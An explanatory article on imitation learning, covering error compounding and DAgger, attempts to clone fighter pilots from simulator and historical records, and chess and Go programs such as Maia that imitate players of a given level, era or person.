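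The volunteers often started the half loop of the split-S before finishing the roll, and Freitas and colleagues added a penalty for this to their score. In a copy of one pilot, that mistake might be what a former squadron mate would recognise. Pooling recordings from 25 people also blurred the differences between them. Sever, Demir and colleagues (2024), in *An Integrated Imitation and Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Robust Agile Aircraft Control*, mention an earlier clone, by Medeiros, that flew the Immelmann turn without a human pilot's small oscillations.

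### How small mistakes add up

A clone can be nearly always right on the recordings and still fly badly, because its errors compound. If it turns slightly too wide, it reaches a position the pilot was never in, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

To see how fast it can grow, divide a fight into T steps, and suppose that in familiar situations the clone departs from the pilot's action with probability ε. In the worst case, one departure leaves it lost, and it gets every later step wrong. A first departure at step t then costs T − t + 1 steps. Its probability is at most ε, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most

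εT + ε(T − 1) + … + ε = εT(T + 1)/2.

This total grows roughly with the square of the fight's length. If the clone can instead recover within k steps, each departure adds about k steps to the total, which is then about kεT, so doubling the fight's length only doubles it.

Mannor's fights lasted 30 to 60 seconds. With ten decisions a second and one departure per thousand decisions, the expected time spent flying wrongly is:

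| Length of fight | Lost after the first mistake | Back on track within a second |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 4.1 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 14.9 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| 120 seconds | 50.2 seconds | 1.2 seconds |

For the 60-second fight, the formula gives 180 steps, or 18 seconds. The exact figure in the table is lower because a clone that is already lost can't get lost again. Even a clone that is right 99.9% of the time has a 45% chance of getting lost during that minute.

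### Asking the expert about the clone's own mistakes

Stéphane Ross and colleagues introduced a remedy in 2011 called *DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a clone on the pilot's recordings.
2. Let the clone fly, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the pilot what he would have done in each of them.
4. Add his answers to the recordings, train again and repeat.

The clone then has examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. According to Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, a clone trained with DAgger falls short of the expert by an amount that grows in proportion to the length of the task if the mistakes are recoverable, meaning that the expert could take over after any single wrong action and lose little. A slightly wide turn is usually recoverable, but failing to turn with an enemy close behind may not be. In the worst case,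 the guarantee for DAgger is no better than the old one for plain cloning.

If the pilot is dead, a historian or serving pilot has to guess the answers to the questions in step 3. These guesses matter most in situations that the recordings don't cover, where there is usually no evidence to check them against. After several rounds, the clone may fly like the dead pilot when things go well and like the living expert when it gets into trouble.

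The expert should also give the probability of each action instead of naming a single one, or the copy will lose the 70/30 split. An expert may also find it hard to say where the stick should be while watching somebody else fly. Some versions of DAgger therefore let a human expert take over when he thinks it necessary, and record what he does.

### Newer results on long flights

Foster and colleagues show that plain cloning can avoid quadratic growth when the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation and the clone is trained to maximise the log probability of the recorded actions. The demonstrator doesn't have to be optimal, so the result covers pilots with bad habits.

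Suppose there are 1,000 candidate policies, one of which is the pilot's, and 30 recorded fights. A candidate that departs from the pilot at some point in 28% of fights has a 0.72³⁰ chance, or about 1 in 19,000, of matching all 30 recordings. The chance that any of the 1,000 candidates is that bad and still matches is therefore at most about 5%. With 300 recordings, the 28% falls to about 3%. These percentages don't depend on the length of a fight. A fight of T steps that includes a departure has at most T wrong steps, so the expected number of wrong steps grows at most in proportion to T.

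The older formula still holds for a fixed ε. But when the same policy acts at every step, a longer fight gives more chances to rule out a wrong candidate, so ε can shrink as T grows. If only winning or losing counts, Foster and colleagues' bound doesn't grow with the length of the fight. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not hurt performance.

These results have two limitations for the pilot in the running example. First, he chooses at random, and Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic growth is sometimes unavoidable for such demonstrators, although it disappears if mistakes are recoverable in a suitable sense. Second, their main results assume that the candidate policies include the pilot's. If he decided by the position of the sun and the recordings omit it, no candidate can match him.

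A more serious problem is that a pilot can put the stick in any position, rather than choosing from a short list of actions. A program can copy "press" or "disengage" exactly, but its stick position will always be a fraction of a degree off the pilot's. If the resulting error grows by 1% per step, at ten steps a second, one foot becomes about 20 feet after half a minute and 390 feet after a minute.

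Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that growth of this kind can occur even in a system that damps out disturbances by itself. They consider two systems, each with its own expert, and too few recordings to tell the two apart. Each expert's corrections steady that expert's system but destabilise the other. Leaving the controls alone would be safe in both systems but would imitate the experts poorly. Any clone that responds smoothly, without random variation, and imitates well will therefore destabilise one of the two.

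In a simulation of such a system, an ordinary clone drifted further and further off. Making no control movements, or random ones, eventually did better than every clone tested. The result also applies to inverse reinforcement learning if the program can't practise in the environment. If the system is unstable to begin with, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out errors growing exponentially. Some First World War fighters, such as the Sopwith Camel, needed constant correction from the pilot.

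These worst cases were constructed to be difficult, and Simchowitz and colleagues also describe ways to avoid them. The proof depends on the program not knowing how the system responds to the controls, but someone copying a pilot in a simulator has that information. Recordings that cover a wide range of situations also help. For example, a stand-in could fly while an instructor nudges the aircraft off course, so that the recordings include many corrections. Bain and Sammut had noted that training with disturbances made clones somewhat more robust, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies such exploration together with *action chunking*, in which the clone commits to several actions at a time.

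*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) casts doubt on the explanation that chunking helps by giving a clone fewer decisions to get wrong. A clone that makes a new decision at every step, but bases it on the situation a few steps earlier, does about as well as one that uses chunks. In the paper's worst case, ordinary cloning errors can double at every step. With chunks of eight actions, they still grow by a factor of at least 9^(1/8), or about 1.3, per step, and a delayed clone has the same reduction in error growth.

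Sammut and colleagues had matched actions to earlier situations to allow for human reaction time, and may have unintentionally gained some of this stability. The delay also makes a copy of a person more realistic. A clone that commits to eight steps at ten steps a second can't respond for 0.8 seconds, which is about as long as a surprised pilot takes to react.

### Clones of fighter pilots

Studies of fighter pilots have mostly used few recordings and short tasks. A Swedish thesis, *On the Efficiency of Transfer Learning in a Fighter Pilot Behavior Modelling*, cloned the behaviour of a human pilot flying a jet in the military simulator Virtual BattleSpace 3. The simulator has several models of how the aircraft responds to the controls, and the thesis examined whether a clone trained with one model needs less new data to learn another. Sever and colleagues describe work on the same problem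 by Sandström and colleagues, in which carefully chosen inputs reduced the amount of training data and let the clone adapt faster to different flight dynamics.

This suggests that a program imitating a historical pilot could first learn to handle the aircraft from plentiful recordings of other people flying, then adjust how it fights using the scarce evidence about that pilot.

For *Autonomous Pop-Up Attack Maneuver Using Imitation Learning*, Dantas (2024) recorded one Brazilian Air Force pilot in a simulator flying 30 pop-up attacks, in which the aircraft climbs quickly to engage a target and then descends to avoid return fire. Dantas trained a neural network with a memory of recent moments to predict the pilot's pitch, roll and throttle inputs. On test data, the predictions accounted for 73% of the variation in those inputs.

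Recordings of a single pilot doing one thing 30 times are close to ideal for copying a style. But Dantas compared the network's predicted inputs with the recorded ones, and doesn't report a flight in which the network was in control. The missing 27% could be harmless noise, or it could include the moment when the pilot rolled towards the target. Dantas also cut every recording to the length of the shortest one, which may have removed the end of the slower attacks.

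In *Imitation learning for modelling air combat behaviour*, researchers at FFI, the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, imitated a demonstration using a behaviour transition network, the kind of layered state machine that experts also write by hand. A genetic algorithm produced many such networks, tested them by having them control aircraft in a simulator, and kept and varied the ones that behaved most like the demonstration. Because the score depended on how the aircraft flew, a network whose small mistakes compounded would have scored badly. Comparing a clone only with recorded actions doesn't penalise it for compounding mistakes in this way.

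The method succeeded in three simple scenarios, but it was slow. A run took up to 44 hours, in which it simulated 92 days of flying. This was about 50 times faster than real time, but still too slow for anything more complicated. FFI mainly blames the simulator, which didn't timestamp the recorded states of the aircraft and so became unreliable when it ran fast. The report recommends building a simpler simulator for machine learning.

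Sever and colleagues had real pilot data from Turkish Aerospace, but very little of it. They wanted a model that could fly a split-S and a chandelle (a climbing turn that reverses direction) in an aircraft under development, and keep up with changes to the design. They combined several methods:

1. They took the rates at which the pilot had rolled, pitched and yawed, and had an automatic controller reproduce them in a simulated F-16 at various speeds and heights. This gave 56 flights with 39,480 samples.
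2. They trained a clone on these flights and improved it with a version of DAgger. The controller stood in for the pilot, and took over whenever the clone's rates strayed too far from his.
3. They froze about 90% of the network and adjusted the rest to the Turkish aircraft, using one real demonstration with 669 samples.
4. When the aircraft changed again, they used reinforcement learning to train a second network, which added corrections to the output of the first.

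The paper gives mean squared errors. Their square roots show how far the rates typically were from the target, in degrees per second:

| Version | Split-S | Chandelle |
|---|---|---|
| Clone in the F-16 | 22 | 7 |
| After one round of DAgger | 7 | 8 |
| After two rounds | 6 | 4 |
| Adjusted to the Turkish aircraft | 4 | 9 |

The adjusted clone did well from a single demonstration, though the test used the same speed and height as that demonstration. It couldn't complete either manoeuvre when Sever and colleagues made the aircraft heavier. They report that the version with reinforcement learning could complete them without new recordings.

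This is probably the most useful method so far for someone with almost no data, but it copies manoeuvres rather than a person. In a footnote, Sever and colleagues say that their "pilot model" has nothing to do with human factors. The 39,480 samples are repetitions of a few manoeuvres under different conditions, so they contain no new decisions by the pilot. The controller that replaced him tracked his rates of turn and would not have recovered from a mistake the way he did.

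To reproduce a historical pilot's flying, the correcting network would need a reward for staying close to the path he would have flown, rather than for winning, and somebody would have to supply that path.

### Copying the last command

Pilots hold the controls still most of the time, so a clone can easily look accurate. Suppose a recording has 50 frames a second and the pilot moves the stick once a second. A program that always repeats the previous stick position is right in 49 frames out of 50, or 98%, but will never begin a manoeuvre.

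Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, trained clones to fly a simulated drone through a forest from one waypoint to the next, using a camera that also measures distance. The clones learned from about 5.5 million frames of flights by a planning program that knew where every tree was. On frames it had not seen, one clone chose the same type of movement as the planner 98.0% of the time, and its speed commands were typically off by only 0.02 metres per second. But it completed none of its 60 missions, crashing in about half of them and running out of time in the others.

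To find out why, Lee replaced one input at a time with the same input from an unrelated frame. The correct commands for two unrelated frames typically differed by 1.13 metres per second. Swapping the camera image or the goal changed the clone's command by 0.01 metres per second. Swapping the record of its last command changed it by 0.85, and brought it close to the correct command for the other frame. The clone was repeating its last command and making almost no use of the camera image.

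Removing that input didn't help. A second clone, trained without it, matched the planner in 93.6% of frames and also failed all 60 missions, because it copied the drone's measured speed instead. Earlier research on self-driving cars had found the same problem in clones that were given the car's speed as an input.

DAgger did only slightly better. The drone completed 21.1% of 180 missions after one round, 12.8% after a second, and between 11.1% and 15.6% in four attempts to train the shortcut away. In situations that its own flying had led to, the first DAgger clone matched the planner's type of movement only 61% of the time. All the answers for these situations came from the planner, so a historian's bad guesses can't explain the failure. However, Lee trained each version only once, and another run might have turned out differently.

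A handwritten safety layer, which kept nearby obstacles in memory for 15 seconds and overrode dangerous commands, raised the success rate of the first DAgger clone to 52.2%. In a copy of a pilot, such a layer would prevent some crashes but make the copy less like the pilot, because the manoeuvres that save the aircraft would be the programmer's.

The 1992 logs were less exposed to this shortcut because they had entries only for moments when the pilot changed a control, and each tree received the settings of the other controls but not of the one it predicted. Anyone copying a pilot from continuous recordings can check for the shortcut by scoring the clone only on moments when the pilot did something new, which is where most of his style shows, or by swapping inputs as Lee did. The most important test is whether the clone can fly. Dantas's 73% and Lee's 98% both come from comparing predictions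 with recordings, and Lee's result shows that even the higher score can mean very little.

### What a historical pilot could have left behind

Cloning requires a record of the situation and the pilot's control movements at the same moment. Modern simulators and flight recorders can provide both, although Mannor couldn't extract manoeuvres from such recordings without an expert's labels. No surviving record of a First or Second World War pilot comes close to providing both, but some records can still settle particular questions.

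Combat reports usually give the date, the place, the rough height, the type of enemy and the result. A researcher could use them to estimate how often the pilot attacked from a given kind of position, if the reports also cover the fights he declined. Suppose he was in such a position 100 times, attacked 70 times and declined 30 times, but reported only half of the fights he declined. The reports would then show 70 attacks in 85 encounters, or 82%. A squadron's log of all its patrols could help correct this figure.

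Gun-camera film, which was common by the Second World War, is the nearest thing to a real recording. The camera normally ran while the pilot was firing, so the film shows a few seconds of what was in front of him. A Messerschmitt 109 has a wingspan of about 10 metres, so if its wings span 2 degrees of the picture, it is about 290 metres away. From enough film, a researcher could measure how far away the pilot opened fire, from what angle and for how long, and how much these varied. These measurements are enough to copy his shooting errors, including their spread, which a clone trained on averages would lose. The film doesn't show how he got into position, or any fight in which he never fired.

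Memoirs and letters describe a pilot's aims, fears and rules of thumb. They may explain why he broke off an attack, which neither a report nor a film can do, so they are more useful for writing rules and reward functions than for training a clone. They can also be used to test the finished copy. If the pilot wrote that he always looked behind him before diving, and the copy never does, either the copy or the memoir is wrong.

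Only re-enactment can provide complete recordings. A stand-in for the dead pilot can fly a simulator of the right aircraft as often as the project can afford. He can also show how the pilot would have responded to the situations the learned policy gets into, which DAgger requires. But nobody can tell from the data which habits are the pilot's and which are the stand-in's.

Several stand-ins are therefore better than one. If five people study the same reports, a clone trained on all five will tend to average out their individual quirks and keep what they have in common. The clean-up effect is useful here, but it won't remove a habit that all five share, such as one learned in modern flight training, and it may also smooth away erratic flying that the reports describe. The researcher would have to put that back, for example by sampling the range at which the clone opens fire from the ranges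 measured on film.

A researcher could test how well a stand-in imitates other pilots by first having him imitate a living one, using only that pilot's written reports and a few seconds of film. The researcher could then compare the imitation with full recordings of the real flights. If it is no closer to that pilot's flying than another pilot's ordinary flying would be, researchers are unlikely to learn much about someone who died a century ago from a clone of the same stand-in.

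## Chess and Go programs that play like a given level, era or person

A written record of a chess or Go game shows every position and the move the player chose in it, so it can serve as a demonstration without changes.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, give three reasons for studying human behaviour through chess. Chess programs have been stronger than any person since 2005, so a program that imitates people need not fail for lack of skill. People played more than a billion games online in 2019 alone, and the websites stored every move and the time it took. Each player also has a rating, which rises after a win and falls after a loss by an amount that depends on the opponent's rating. On Lichess, the free website that supplied the games, the average rating was 1525, and 5% of players were below 1000 and 10% above 2000.

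A strong chess program, or *engine*, can estimate how much each move reduced a player's chance of winning. Researchers can therefore measure a player's errors separately from how well a program imitating that player reproduces them.

### Three ways to make a weaker opponent

Chess engines became too strong to be enjoyable opponents, so programmers weakened them. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested whether the weakened versions play like weak humans. They took 10,000 games from each of nine rating ranges, from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999. They left out the first five moves by each side, which players often know by heart, and moves by players with less than 30 seconds left. In the remaining positions, about 500,000 per range, they counted how often each program chose the human's move.

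Stockfish, the leading engine, searches through possible continuations, so people usually weaken it by limiting how many moves ahead it looks. Leela is an open-source version of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself. Leela's early versions are weak because they had not trained for long. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built Maia by training a network like AlphaZero's on human games.

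| Program | Versions tested | Moves matched | Players it matches best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish with limited search | 15 | 33–41% | The strongest, for every version |
| Leela at different stages of training | 8 | Up to 46% | Little difference for most versions |
| Maia | 9 | 46–53% | Those near the rating it trained on |

Limiting Stockfish's search made it lose more often but did not make it play more like a human. Even for weak players, the version of Stockfish that best predicts their moves is close to the strongest available. The likely reason is that a shallow search misses everything beyond a fixed number of moves and nothing before it, whereas a human beginner can overlook an immediate threat on the far side of the board and still remember a long trap from a book.

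Early versions of Leela are half-trained networks, and their mistakes differ from a beginner's. One version of middling strength chose the same move as human players 40% of the time, whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

Maia's network predicts the move a person made, while AlphaZero's predicts the best move. Each of the nine versions learned from 12 million games between players in one rating range. Maia receives the last 12 half-moves, which raised its accuracy by about three percentage points. It does not search, because even a small search lowered accuracy by five to ten percentage points.

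Maia matched both the good and bad moves of human players better than Leela did. However, the versions trained on 1100-rated and 1900-rated players chose the same move in 65% of positions, so much of what Maia learned is how people in general play chess, and only a fairly small part is what separates a weak club player from a good one.

### Maia-3 and the knowledge inside a weak player

Maia-2 (2024) replaced the nine networks with a single one that takes the players' ratings as an input. Its successor is Maia-3, which Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, tested on 884,049 positions from fast games:

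| Program | Parameters | Moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the version nearest the player's rating | 92 million | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| Allie | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, smallest version | 5 million | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, largest version | 79 million | 57.1% |

Allie treats a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model treats text as a sequence of words. It also searches longer in positions where it predicts a person would think longer, though this added only 0.2 points. Maia-3 takes each of the 64 squares as a separate input, and its design reflects how pieces move between them.

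Maia-3 represents a rating k as a mixture of two learned lists of numbers, or *vectors*:

vector for k = (5000 − k)/5000 × weak vector + k/5000 × strong vector

A rating of 1500 is represented by a mixture of 70% of the weak-player vector and 30% of the strong-player vector. All ratings lie on the line between these two vectors, so two equally strong players with different styles get the same vector. But a researcher can replace the mixture with a vector trained on one person's games.

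The remaining 43% of moves are not all failures of the model, because chess players, like the pilot, don't always repeat their choices.

Monroe and colleagues also used their network design in Leela, where it added over 100 rating points and helped Leela beat Stockfish in tournaments. The same design can therefore produce a superhuman engine or one that plays like an average club player, depending on the games it learns from. *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) lets the user choose the strength and opening with a written request.

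A model that plays like a beginner may still contain an expert's knowledge. For *Playing Dumb* (2026), Jiao, Eilender and colleagues collected over a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at low rating settings and plays the best move at high ones. They trained simple classifiers to detect, from the network's internal activity, whether each of 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, was present on the board. Their average accuracy was about 96% and hardly changed with the rating setting.

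Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the last layer, which turns that internal activity into a move. In the lowest rating band, the share of best moves rose from 14% to 83%. This suggests that the network still represents the threat at a low setting but outputs a move that ignores it, because weak players often ignore such threats. Maia-2 solves all of the tested positions at high settings, so the result may not hold for positions it never solves.

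This makes no difference to someone who only wants an opponent that loses like a beginner, but it matters to a teacher who uses the model to find out what a beginner knows, since the beginner may not have noticed the threat.

### Why the likeliest move can be too good

A model of human play gives each legal move a probability, and a programmer must decide how the program uses these probabilities to pick a move. Suppose 40% of players at some level find the best move in a position, and the rest divide evenly among four mistakes. An accurate model gives the best move a probability of 0.40 and each mistake 0.15. A program that always plays the most likely move plays the best move every time, although 60% of the players it copies make a mistake.

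Always playing the most likely move is in effect a majority vote among the players. A *temperature* T lets the program play anywhere between this vote and sampling moves as often as people play them. Each move's chance is proportional to its probability raised to the power 1/T. If people play the best move 40% of the time and each of four mistakes 15% of the time, the program does the same at T = 1. At T = 0.5, the best move has a weight of 0.40² = 0.16 and the four mistakes together have 4 × 0.15² = 0.09, so the program plays the best move 64% of the time. Near T = 0, it plays the best move almost always.

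Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, report that at low temperatures the weakest Maia models seem to outplay the people they imitate. They attribute this to averaging, which removes individual mistakes. This is the clean-up effect with a whole population as the demonstrator. In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues called such cases *transcendence*. They trained a network on records of chess games, found that it could sometimes play better than every player in its training data, and proved that a low temperature can allow this.

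A low temperature removes only the errors that vary, as with clones of a single pilot. If 60% of the players fall into the same trap, the program will fall into it every time.

Voting may also explain why most versions of Maia were most accurate for players rated slightly above the range they were trained on. The version trained on players rated 1100–1199, for example, was most accurate for players rated 1200–1299. The move that most 1100-rated players choose is probably a little better than the move a typical player at that level chooses.

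A faithful copy should sample moves at a temperature of 1, but this exposes small errors in the model. If the network wrongly gives a total probability of 1% on each turn to moves that no person would consider, the program has a 33% chance of playing at least one of them in 40 moves. Programmers can exclude very unlikely moves, but this also excludes some real blunders. Move-matching accuracy can't show which temperature is right, because it scores only the most likely move.

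### Strong players and human-anchored search

Models that copy strong players, by contrast, play too weakly. According to Jacob and colleagues, the Maia model of 1900-rated players seems to play clearly below their level even at a low temperature, except in bullet chess, where players have almost no time to calculate. In Go, networks that learned from the games of top players reached only a middling expert level.

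Strong players work out what will follow from a move, while a network without search has to recognise a good move from the position alone. If the network has learned that grandmasters often sacrifice a bishop in a certain kind of position, it may play the sacrifice and then miss the follow-up that justified it. An agent has the same problem if it copies a pilot's snap shots but can't aim as well as he does.

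Jacob and colleagues added search but kept it close to human play. Let τ(a) be the probability that the human model gives to move a, and let Q(a) be the value that the search finds for that move. The program looks for the probabilities π(a) that maximise

Σ π(a)·Q(a) − λ · KL(π ‖ τ),

where the positive number λ sets the cost of departing from human play. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one move to another must bring no gain. This requires Q(a) − λ log(π(a)/τ(a)) to be the same for every move, which gives

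π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ).

Suppose 70% of players choose a natural move that wins half the time, and 30% choose a difficult one that wins 60% of the time. The odds of the difficult move are then (0.3/0.7) · exp(0.1/λ):

| Policy | Natural move | Difficult move | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human model | 70% | 30% | 53.0% |
| Anchored search, λ = 0.5 | 66% | 34% | 53.4% |
| Anchored search, λ = 0.05 | 24% | 76% | 57.6% |

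As λ grows, the program plays more like the human model, and as λ approaches zero, it almost always plays the best move. If the human model gives every move the same probability, the formula becomes Boltzmann-rational choice with λ as the temperature. A move with zero probability in the human model keeps zero probability at any λ, so a copy of Richthofen anchored to a model that gives looping zero probability would never loop.

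The formula suppresses more damaging habits more strongly, though. At λ = 0.05, it cuts the odds of a habit that loses 0.01 of a win by a factor of about 1.2, and the odds of one that loses 0.1 by a factor of 7.4. A player's best-known weakness may well be one of the more damaging habits, which disappear first.

For chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores one continuation at a time and favours moves that look valuable or that the human model considers likely. A constant sets how much weight the human model gets. This search solves a similar problem approximately, but with π and τ swapped in the KL divergence, so the formula above is only a rough guide to it. With 50 continuations per move, it matched human moves at these rates:

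| Model | No search | Best anchor | Weakest anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, players rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Maia, players rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Maia, players rated 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

Search improved prediction most for the strongest chess players, as expected if they calculate more. It hurt prediction when the anchor was too weak, which probably explains why McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found in 2020 that search made Maia's predictions worse.

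With some settings, the programs won more than 90% of games against the same model without search and still predicted human moves better than that model did. Jacob and colleagues did not test the programs against people, so it isn't clear that a copy of 1900-rated players would earn a rating of 1900. Someone building such a copy could adjust the anchor until its rating reached 1900.

Tree search of this kind doesn't work for Diplomacy, a seven-player game in which everyone moves at once. Jacob and colleagues developed piKL-Hedge for this game, using the KL penalty exactly as written above. With λ = 0.1, it predicted human moves about as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much as pure imitation.

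### From a level to a person

In 2022 McIlroy-Young and colleagues retrained Maia on the games of single players. According to the summary in *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026), this raised accuracy by four to five points but needed at least 5,000 games from each player. With about 1,000 games, the original Maia was often better. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 5,000 games take about 1,000 hours to play, and fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played that many.

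Recognising a player is easier than imitating one, because the program only has to pick a name from a list. McIlroy-Young and colleagues had already shown in 2021 that a network can identify players from a few of their games. Tang and colleagues use recognition as a first step towards imitation in their program Maia4All:

1. They choose *prototypes*, players at every level who have played a great many games. They retrain Maia-2 on these games and give each prototype a personal vector in place of the vector for a rating.
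2. A second network learns to tell from a set of moves which prototype played them.
3. When a new player arrives, this network finds the prototypes whose play is most similar. A weighted average of their vectors becomes the new player's starting vector.
4. Training then adjusts only that vector to fit the new player's games and leaves the rest of the network alone.

Tang and colleagues tested Maia4All on 110 players who were not prototypes. With about 20 games (800 positions) from each player, it matched 53.2% of their later moves, compared with 51.5% for Maia-2. Adjusting a vector in Maia-2 directly, without the prototypes, reached 51.9%. With 500 games per player, Maia4All reached 53.7%, so the first 20 games provided most of the improvement.

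The matching network can also identify players by itself. Given about 20 of a player's games, it picked the right player from 1,100 candidates 89% of the time. But all 1,100 were prototypes whose games the network had trained on, so the result doesn't show that it could identify a player it hadn't trained on, or detect that a player was not among the candidates.

If a network were trained in this way on many other pilots, only a short list of numbers would have to be set from the scarce evidence about one man. That evidence would still have to include recordings of his decisions. For comparison, 20 chess games provide 800 decisions.

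Maia4All's improvement may not be entirely due to style. When Tang and colleagues plotted the players' starting vectors, weak players were at one end and strong players at the other, so a personal vector may partly correct a slightly inaccurate rating.

### Separating style from strength

Carlson's program, Matilda, adds calculation and a personal vector to Maia-3, and Carlson measures the effect of each. Maia-3 first proposes its 16 most likely moves, which nearly always include the one the person played. Stockfish scores these moves, and a small network then adjusts Maia-3's probabilities using the scores and a vector of 32 numbers for the player. The adjustments are all zero before training, so Matilda starts out identical to Maia-3.

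Carlson kept 10% of the players out of training. For the rest, he trained Matilda on the first 85% of each player's decisions and tested it on the last 15%. He also removed accounts that Lichess had labelled as programs or flagged for breaking its rules. These accounts supplied 76% to 98% of the raw data for players rated above 3000, so a model trained on the unfiltered games would have learned play at that level mostly from engines.

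The main measure is the average log probability of the move actually played, with the sign reversed so that lower is better. Calculation and the personal vector reduced it by these amounts:

| Rating | Matilda without personal vectors, compared with Maia-3 | Further reduction from personal vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 2500–2600 | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 2800–2900 | 4.3% | 0.5% |
| 2900–3000 | 12.0% | 1.5% |
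| Above 3000 | 21.9% | 1.1% |

In the top group, the full program matched 68.4% of moves, compared with 61.1% for Maia-3. Some of that gain came from slower games, which Maia-3 had not trained on. For fast games alone, the 21.9% figure falls to 18.5%.

To check whether calculation was responsible, Carlson trained two smaller versions that differed only in whether they received Stockfish's scores. The scores helped most when the move Maia-3 ranked first was a tactical mistake that the human had avoided. This supports Jacob and colleagues' view that imitation alone is not enough to model strong players, because they calculate.

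Carlson then tested whether the personal vectors encoded strength as well as style by trying to predict each player's rating from their vector. The vectors explained only 12% of the variation in rating among club players and 16% among players above 2500. Maia-3 already receives the rating as an input, so repeating it in the vector would add little. Above about 2600, Maia-3 uses ratings unreliably, and Carlson accepts that some of the gain for grandmasters reflects strength.

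Personal vectors were most useful for the weakest players. The reduction was 1.4% for those rated 1000–1250 and 0.3% for those rated 2250–2500. Carlson suggests that more moves seem reasonable to weak players, so their choices differ more. A new player's vector began to help after about 60 decisions, or roughly two games.

### Players and eras of the past

KataGo, an open-source Go program, includes a network that predicts human moves. According to Carlson, the network's inputs include the player's rank and, for professionals, the year. A user can therefore choose the style of a particular period, which is the closest these programs come to a historical opponent without modelling a named person.

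A program can learn to play Go like professionals of a past era because the game's old records are complete. Jacob and colleagues trained their model on about 73,000 professional games played between 1900 and 2014. The vector for a year represents the average professional of that time, so a player who ignored the fashions of his day would need a separate vector.

Carlson adapted Matilda to Go, replacing Maia-3 with KataGo's human network and Stockfish with KataGo's search. Search improved the prediction of professionals' moves by 1.8% for games from 2014–15 and by 2.2% for games from 2025, a difference within the margin of error. It made almost no difference to the prediction of amateurs' moves.

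Between those two periods, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players, and professionals began to study with programs. If search helped only because today's professionals memorise the programs' moves, it should have helped much less with the earlier games. Carlson concludes that the professionals of 2014 found many of the same moves by calculating for themselves.

Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, imitated the play of 16 leading chess players of the 20th century, including Alekhine, Capablanca, Fischer and Kasparov. They left Maia-2 unchanged and trained one new vector per player. On games not used in training, this raised the average accuracy of predicting the players' moves only from 45.0% to 45.5%. Adding tree search reduced it to 26.3%.

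Sogliuzzo and colleagues argue that accuracy is a poor measure of style, because it penalises natural variation, and propose another. They take the board before and after each move, compress the pair to a point on a two-dimensional map and divide the map into 225 cells. They then compare how often the player's moves and the copy's moves fall in each cell, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

| Compared with the player's training games | Average divergence |
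|---|---|
| The same player's other games | 0.046 |
| Maia-2 | 0.159 |
| Maia-2 with a personal vector | 0.141 |
| Maia-2 with a personal vector and search | 0.101 |

By this measure, the version with the worst accuracy is the best copy. But the measure compares overall frequencies, so it can miss moves made in the wrong positions. The two most similar players also had a divergence of 0.101, so the average copy with search was no closer to its target than these two players were to each other.

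Sogliuzzo and colleagues warn that search and compression may have smoothed the distributions without making the play more faithful. They also note that differences between the players partly reflect changes in chess theory over the century. The fall in accuracy is also suspiciously large, since even the weakest anchor that Jacob and colleagues tried lowered it by less than four points. The search may have relied on poor estimates of who was winning.

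### Letting two copies play each other

In all these tests, a model gives one move at a time in positions that people reached. In *Amadeus*, Hanna (2026) tested whole games between copies of eight grandmasters, including Magnus Carlsen, Hikaru Nakamura and Fabiano Caruana. Hanna withheld all 1,609 games the eight had played against each other, so the copies learned only from the grandmasters' games against other people. Hanna also trained the underlying network from scratch, because the public version of Maia-3 might have learned from the withheld games.

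One method replaced Maia-3's rating vector with a personal vector for each grandmaster. The other took the network's five most likely moves and adjusted their scores with a personal vector. In both, the program then sampled a move with probability proportional to p · exp(−2c), where p is the model's probability and c is how many pawns the move loses according to Stockfish. This is the formula for anchored search with λ equal to half a pawn. The factor exp(−2c) makes a move that loses a pawn about seven times less likely, and is meant to stop the copies from playing moves too poor for a grandmaster.

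In games against outsiders that Hanna had set aside, each grandmaster's own vector predicted his moves better than any of the other seven vectors did. With the second method, it gave the actual move a probability only about 2% higher, on average, than another grandmaster's vector. If that advantage held over ten games of 40 moves, it would multiply to odds of about 3,600 to 1 in favour of the right player. Tiny differences in each move can therefore add up to strong evidence of who is playing, which is why programs recognise players easily although personal vectors add so little to the accuracy of move prediction.

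Each pair of copies then played 10,000 games. Hanna compared these with the real games using the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the differences between two sets of frequencies:

| | Openings | Results |
|---|---|---|
| General model for both players | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Personal vector in place of the rating | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Personal adjustment of the five likeliest moves | 0.44 | 0.16 |

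The second method made the choice of openings much more realistic but did not improve the results. To check that the added realism came from the individual players, Hanna tried all 40,320 ways of assigning the eight copies to the eight names. The correct assignment matched the real openings best.

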